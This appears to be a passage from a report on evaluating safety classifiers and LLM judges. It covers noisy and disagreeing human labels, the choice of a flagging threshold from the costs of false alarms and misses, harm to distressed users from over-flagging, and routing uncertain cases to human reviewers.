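Wrong labels also make classifiers look more alike. With one expert's labels, a true difference of 5 points between two classifiers shrinks to 3.5, and a team would need about twice as many test items to detect it. If a classifier scores well above 85% against this expert, either the expert is more accurate than the team thought or the classifier makes some of the same mistakes. Shared mistakes are likely if the expert also labelled the training data.

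The effect on recall can be much larger when the harm is rare. If 100 of 10,000 messages are unsafe, and an expert recognises 90% of the unsafe messages but wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones, the expert labels 189 messages unsafe, of which 90 are. A perfect classifier flags the 100 unsafe messages and matches the expert on 90 of them. Against the expert's labels, its precision is 90% but its recall is only 48%. Training the classifier to raise that recall would teach it to repeat the expert's false alarms.

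Disagreement between raters limits a classifier's score even if nobody makes a mistake. In Bazaid and Zubiaga's dataset, a classifier that gives one answer per comment can match at most 89% of the individual ratings. Even if it always gives the majority's answer, it misses one of the three ratings on every split comment. Carelessness probably explains only a minority of those splits, because raters contradicted their own earlier label on 6.6% of repeated comments, while any two raters disagreed on about 23%.

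### When more than one label is defensible

Some careful raters would accept either label for a borderline reply, but most rating forms allow only one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows how this restriction can lead a team to choose the wrong automated judge.

Suppose clinicians rate 100 replies as safe or unsafe. They find 60 clear-cut and would accept either label for the other 40, but they call all 40 safe when the form makes them choose. Judge A accepts the same labels as the clinicians on every reply but picks "unsafe" whenever both are acceptable, so it matches their answers on 60 replies. Judge B picks "safe" for those 40 but gets 20 of the clear-cut replies wrong, so it matches on 80. The usual check would select judge B, even though it makes 20 plain errors and judge A makes none.

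Guerdan and colleagues tested eight commercial models as judges on 11 tasks, which covered properties such as toxicity and factual consistency. They asked each model both to pick one label and to list every label it considered reasonable. On one task, rating whether summaries were fluent, judges that picked the negative label also accepted the positive one between about 10% and 53% of the time, depending on the model. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on this task by one common measure of agreement with human raters, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo instead added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate.

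The size of the problem in practice is uncertain because the existing datasets recorded only one choice per human rater. Guerdan and colleagues therefore had to simulate how often raters would have accepted both labels. When the simulated raters rarely accepted both, the best conventional measure was almost as good as the new one. The gap grew once about 20% to 30% of the raters who had picked the negative label would also have accepted the positive one.

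The first recommendation is to tell raters what to do when both labels seem reasonable, or to add a clearly defined "maybe" option. If that isn't possible, raters should mark every label they consider defensible. A team that has already collected single choices can ask raters to label a small sample both ways and use it to correct the rest. In the experiments, a sample of 100 items worked almost as well as complete data.

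### Choosing a threshold

Let *p* be the classifier's probability of harm, *C* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. Flagging an item costs (1 − *p*)*C* on average, and letting it through costs *pM*. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *M*)

If a miss is nine times worse than a false alarm, the threshold for flagging an item is a 0.1 probability of harm. When the share of "unsafe" votes is a fair estimate of that probability, one "unsafe" vote in three is enough to flag the item. A majority vote sets the threshold at 0.5, which treats the two mistakes as equally bad. With three raters, it is still the best rule as long as neither mistake is more than twice as bad as the other.

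A vote share can be a very poor estimate of the probability of harm if most dissent is error. In the earlier example with one harmful message in 1,000, a single "unsafe" vote out of three leaves only about a 0.1% chance that the message is harmful, because the two "safe" votes outweigh it. Two "unsafe" votes raise the chance to about 45%. With a threshold of 0.1, the majority rule happens to be right in this example. If the votes instead reflect different clinical standards, a share of one-third means a third of clinicians object to the reply. The company then has to decide how much weight to give that minority, because the formula doesn't determine it.

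The kind of training label matters more at low thresholds than at 0.5. Suppose 15% of clinicians would call a certain type of reply unsafe. A classifier trained on their vote shares learns a probability of 0.15 and flags the reply at a threshold of 0.1. A classifier trained on the majority labels of three-person panels learns a probability of 0.06 and does not flag it. At a threshold of 0.5, neither classifier flags it. Muhumuza and colleagues scored each model's most likely label, and Bazaid and Zubiaga used a threshold of 0.5, so neither study could show how much soft labels help a company that wants to act on a minority's concerns.

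### The cost of flagging people in distress

A team that thinks only about missed suicides will set *M* very high and flag almost any sad message. But *C* includes harm to users. Someone who mentions a dead parent may get a refusal and a phone number instead of a conversation, and may decide not to raise the subject again. People who talk openly about distress are the most exposed to these mistakes.

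The right threshold also depends on what the flag does. An unnecessary crisis line in an otherwise normal reply does little harm. If omitting a needed one would be 49 times worse, the threshold for adding it is 0.02. Ending the conversation could leave a distressed person with nobody to talk to, so it needs a much higher threshold. A single "unsafe" label used for both actions will be too strict for one or too lenient for the other.

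The simple formula assumes that flagging does not harm people who are at risk. If the company's response does harm *D* to someone it correctly flags, the threshold becomes *C* / (*C* + *M* − *D*). With *C* at 1, *M* at 9 and *D* at 4, the threshold rises from 0.1 to about 0.17. If the response is as harmful as doing nothing, no threshold makes flagging worthwhile, and the company should improve the response before it adjusts the classifier.

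False alarms can also be concentrated in one kind of speech. On the combined test set, GPT-5.6 Terra had a slightly higher macro-F1 than the Arabic models Bazaid and Zubiaga trained, but it made different mistakes. They examined 89 comments that GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged as sexist and both trained models correctly passed. Of these, 35 gave religious advice or advice about modesty, and all three raters had judged 23 of the 35 not sexist. A suicide-risk classifier could similarly raise many of its false alarms on people who describe their recovery from a past attempt. A team couldn't see this from the overall score, so it needs to read the false alarms and sort them by topic.

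### Sending difficult cases to a person

A company can send some items to human reviewers instead of flagging or passing every item automatically. Suppose a false alarm counts as a loss of 1, a miss as 9 and a review as 0.3, and the reviewer is always right. If an item has probability *p* of being harmful, the expected loss is 9*p* for passing it and 1 − *p* for flagging it. Review is the best choice when both are above 0.3, so the company should review items with a *p* between about 0.03 and 0.7. Most of that range is below 0.5, so sending reviewers only the items the classifier is least sure about, those near 0.5, would leave out many that they should see. If reviewers make mistakes or take hours to respond, review is worth less and the range narrows.

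Muhumuza and colleagues propose routing by expected disagreement instead. Their per-rater model had low confidence when it confused hateful posts with offensive ones, but they report its confidence only on errors. If it was equally unsure about posts it got right, routing by low confidence would send reviewers many posts that don't need review. Bazaid and Zubiaga's results are also discouraging, since none of their models could reliably identify the comments that had divided raters.

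Disagreement among several models is another possible signal. In Liu and colleagues' system, the three model raters split on 38 of 392 generated images. Debate settled 27 of those, and the remaining 11, or 2.8% of all the images, went to the stronger jury. Human reviewers could manage that workload, but the three initial raters were copies of the same model, so they may have agreed on wrong answers.

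A separate test with two human experts suggests that model disagreement is a weak guide to human disagreement. The experts disagreed on 24 of 100 images selected by the disagreement-guided process and on 17 of 100 from an ordinary process. The difference could easily be due to chance. Even if it is real, routing by model disagreement would send people many cases that experts agree on and miss many that they disagree on. A company can measure what its own routing misses by also sending reviewers a small random sample of the conversations the classifier handled automatically.
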